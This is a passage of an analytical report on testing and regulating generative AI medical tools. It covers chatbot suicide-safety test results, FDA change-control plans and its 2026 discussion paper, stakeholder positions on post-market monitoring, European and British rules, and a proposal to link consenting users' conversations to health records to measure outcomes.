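OpenAI published test results for an updated GPT-5 at the same time. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated tests rated 91% of the new model's replies as meeting OpenAI's standards, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so the right answer was often debatable. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models.

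Anthropic published comparable results for Claude in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer test conversations, it did so 86% of the time. When it took over real conversations that older versions of Claude had begun, it did so 70% of the time. That last test was deliberately hard, because the model had to change course mid-conversation. But a vulnerable user may be in such a conversation when an update arrives, and a regression test made up of single messages would miss the problem.

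### Agreeing on changes in advance

Regulators have to decide which of these tests a company must pass before it changes a medical device. In the United States, a significant change normally needs a new application. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA approve certain changes in advance. In the plan, the company states what it intends to change, how it will test each change, what result the change must achieve, and what the risks are.

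A company that sells mammography software might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many cancers as the old one on a fixed set of 5,000 scans, without more false alarms. The company can release the new version without a new application only if it passes this test.

Covington notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them and the FDA issued formal guidance. They suit a company that decides when and how to retrain its own model. They suit generative tools less well, because the makers of these tools may depend on a foundation model that another company updates unpredictably. The device industry group AdvaMed (2024) argued that the FDA could adapt the plans to generative AI by agreeing on guardrails at approval and allowing changes within them. Such a plan would have to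 specify how to test any new model before the device maker knows what the supplier will change.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices covers most of the methods described above. It proposes judging a device's risk by how much harm an error could do and how independently the device acts, from giving information to acting without supervision. A maker would first test the device's medical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication and performance across different patients. The maker would then confirm the results with real patient data, through a shadow deployment, or in a study of patients if the risk called for one.

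The paper concedes that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted in DHInsights, *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). For many devices, the FDA suggests asking whether they do at least as well as a typical clinician or a panel of experts. That is a sensible target for average performance, but a faulty model may make the same mistake with every similar patient in the country, whereas clinicians' mistakes vary from one to another.

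Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, for devices already in use, the FDA is considering repeat benchmarking, clinicians' review of samples and monitoring for declining performance. The law firm adds that the FDA has not decided how to handle changes to these devices, including changes made by a foundation model's supplier. The options range from a note in the manufacturer's own records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

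The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at approval in return for closer monitoring of a device afterwards. Adrienne Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the agency has offered a similar exchange for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. She also points out that American quality rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes a device's design, whereas a generative device may drift without a design change.

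The exchange is reasonable for a tool whose mistakes show quickly and do little damage, such as one that drafts appointment letters. It is much riskier for software that reads scans for cancer, because a missed tumour may not be discovered for two years. In both cases the FDA would need the staff to read the monitoring data and the power to act on them. The agency has left open whether it already has the legal authority to carry out these ideas.

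Formal rules may be years away, and vendors could release many versions of a tool in the meantime. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later.

### Who should do the monitoring

The main groups had already set out their positions in late 2025, when the FDA asked how to measure AI devices' performance in use. MedTech Dive reported a clear split among the more than 100 replies. AdvaMed opposed new monitoring rules for all AI devices and said existing quality rules were strong enough. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, might not need monitoring after approval.

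That last argument is weak because a locked model can still fail when a hospital buys a new scanner or its patients change, as the Toronto team found. A device maker may also believe its product is locked while a supplier is changing the underlying model.

Hospitals wanted monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it. The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member organisations (*AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2025), said some hospitals, especially rural ones, lack the staff to do this. It proposed requiring manufacturers to do anything from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on the risk. It also wanted the FDA's incident reports to cover risks specific to AI. The American College of Surgeons agreed that vendors should do the monitoring.

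Patients asked for things that neither group had emphasised. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wanted monitoring to count extra visits, extra tests, delays and distress, which ordinary measures of performance leave out. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted companies to disclose when they update a model.

The 2026 discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that doctors' and hospitals' groups again said the makers of generative devices should be responsible for their safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, wants tests of specific tasks instead of a general certificate of competence, and examples of when a shadow deployment would count as enough evidence. Its *Chamber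 Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) also argues that, for tools that tell people whether to seek care, the FDA should weigh both missed emergencies and unnecessary advice to seek care. Sending healthy people to hospital also does harm, and a tool tested only for missed emergencies could pass by sending everyone to hospital.

The manufacturer should run regression tests, because it controls the product and can see how it performs for every customer. But it can't see what happened to the patients, or that a nurse has started using the tool for something it wasn't meant to do. Leaving all monitoring to manufacturers would work only if hospitals were required to send them that information.

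### Europe and Britain

European law already requires every device manufacturer to collect and analyse data on its products in use, and to report on medium- and high-risk devices every one or two years. In the United States, the FDA relies more on incident reports and on orders to study particular devices. Under the EU's AI Act, much as under the American rule, a change doesn't require a new assessment if the company specified it at the first assessment and the assessor examined it then. This leaves the same gap when a foundation model's supplier makes an update that nobody specified in advance.

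In 2023, Britain's regulator, the MHRA, published principles for change control plans jointly with the FDA and Canada's health department. It has also run a supervised testing scheme, the AI Airlock, since 2024. One of the first products in the scheme was a service from Newton's Tree that monitors AI tools across hospitals. Such a service could show whether a change affects a single hospital or every hospital at once. A change that affects every hospital at once is likely to come from an update.

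### Finding out what happened to the patient

None of these checks shows whether a chatbot's user came to harm. A conversation usually ends once the user has an answer, so the log doesn't record whether that person later recovers or dies. A judge can rate an answer as dangerous, but some people will ignore dangerous advice, and others will be hurt by following advice that looked safe.

The simplest remedy would be for the chatbot to ask users what happened next. A week after someone describes chest pain, it could ask whether they saw a doctor and what the doctor found. This would cost little and might reveal failures that no judge had recognised. But people who are in hospital or have died won't answer, so the replies would make the tool look safer than it is.

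Linking conversations to health records would capture those people. Since January 2026, some ChatGPT users in the United States have been able to connect their medical records, but the purpose is to get more personal answers. To study safety, a developer could send an independent body each consenting user's identity, the dates of their health conversations, the version they used and a code for the topic, but not the conversations themselves. The body would match these details with hospital records, which the developer would never see, and publish only totals, such as the number of heart attacks within 30 days of a conversation for each version. Researchers in England already work in a similar way with OpenSAFELY, which runs their analyses inside the systems that store family doctors' records and releases only summary results.

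The number of volunteers needed is large but feasible. Detecting one extra heart attack per 10,000 users would take about 16 million people on each of two versions, the same as for a randomised rollout. About 11% of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week would have to volunteer. Detecting an unusual harm, such as bromide poisoning, would take far fewer people.

Volunteers would give up some privacy even if nobody read their messages. A topic code for overdose or abortion is sensitive by itself, and a date and a hospital admission may be enough to identify someone. Others may also demand the data. In 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by news publishers ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. An independent body could reduce these risks by deleting the link between a person and their records once it had counted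 the outcomes, but then nobody could investigate individual cases later.
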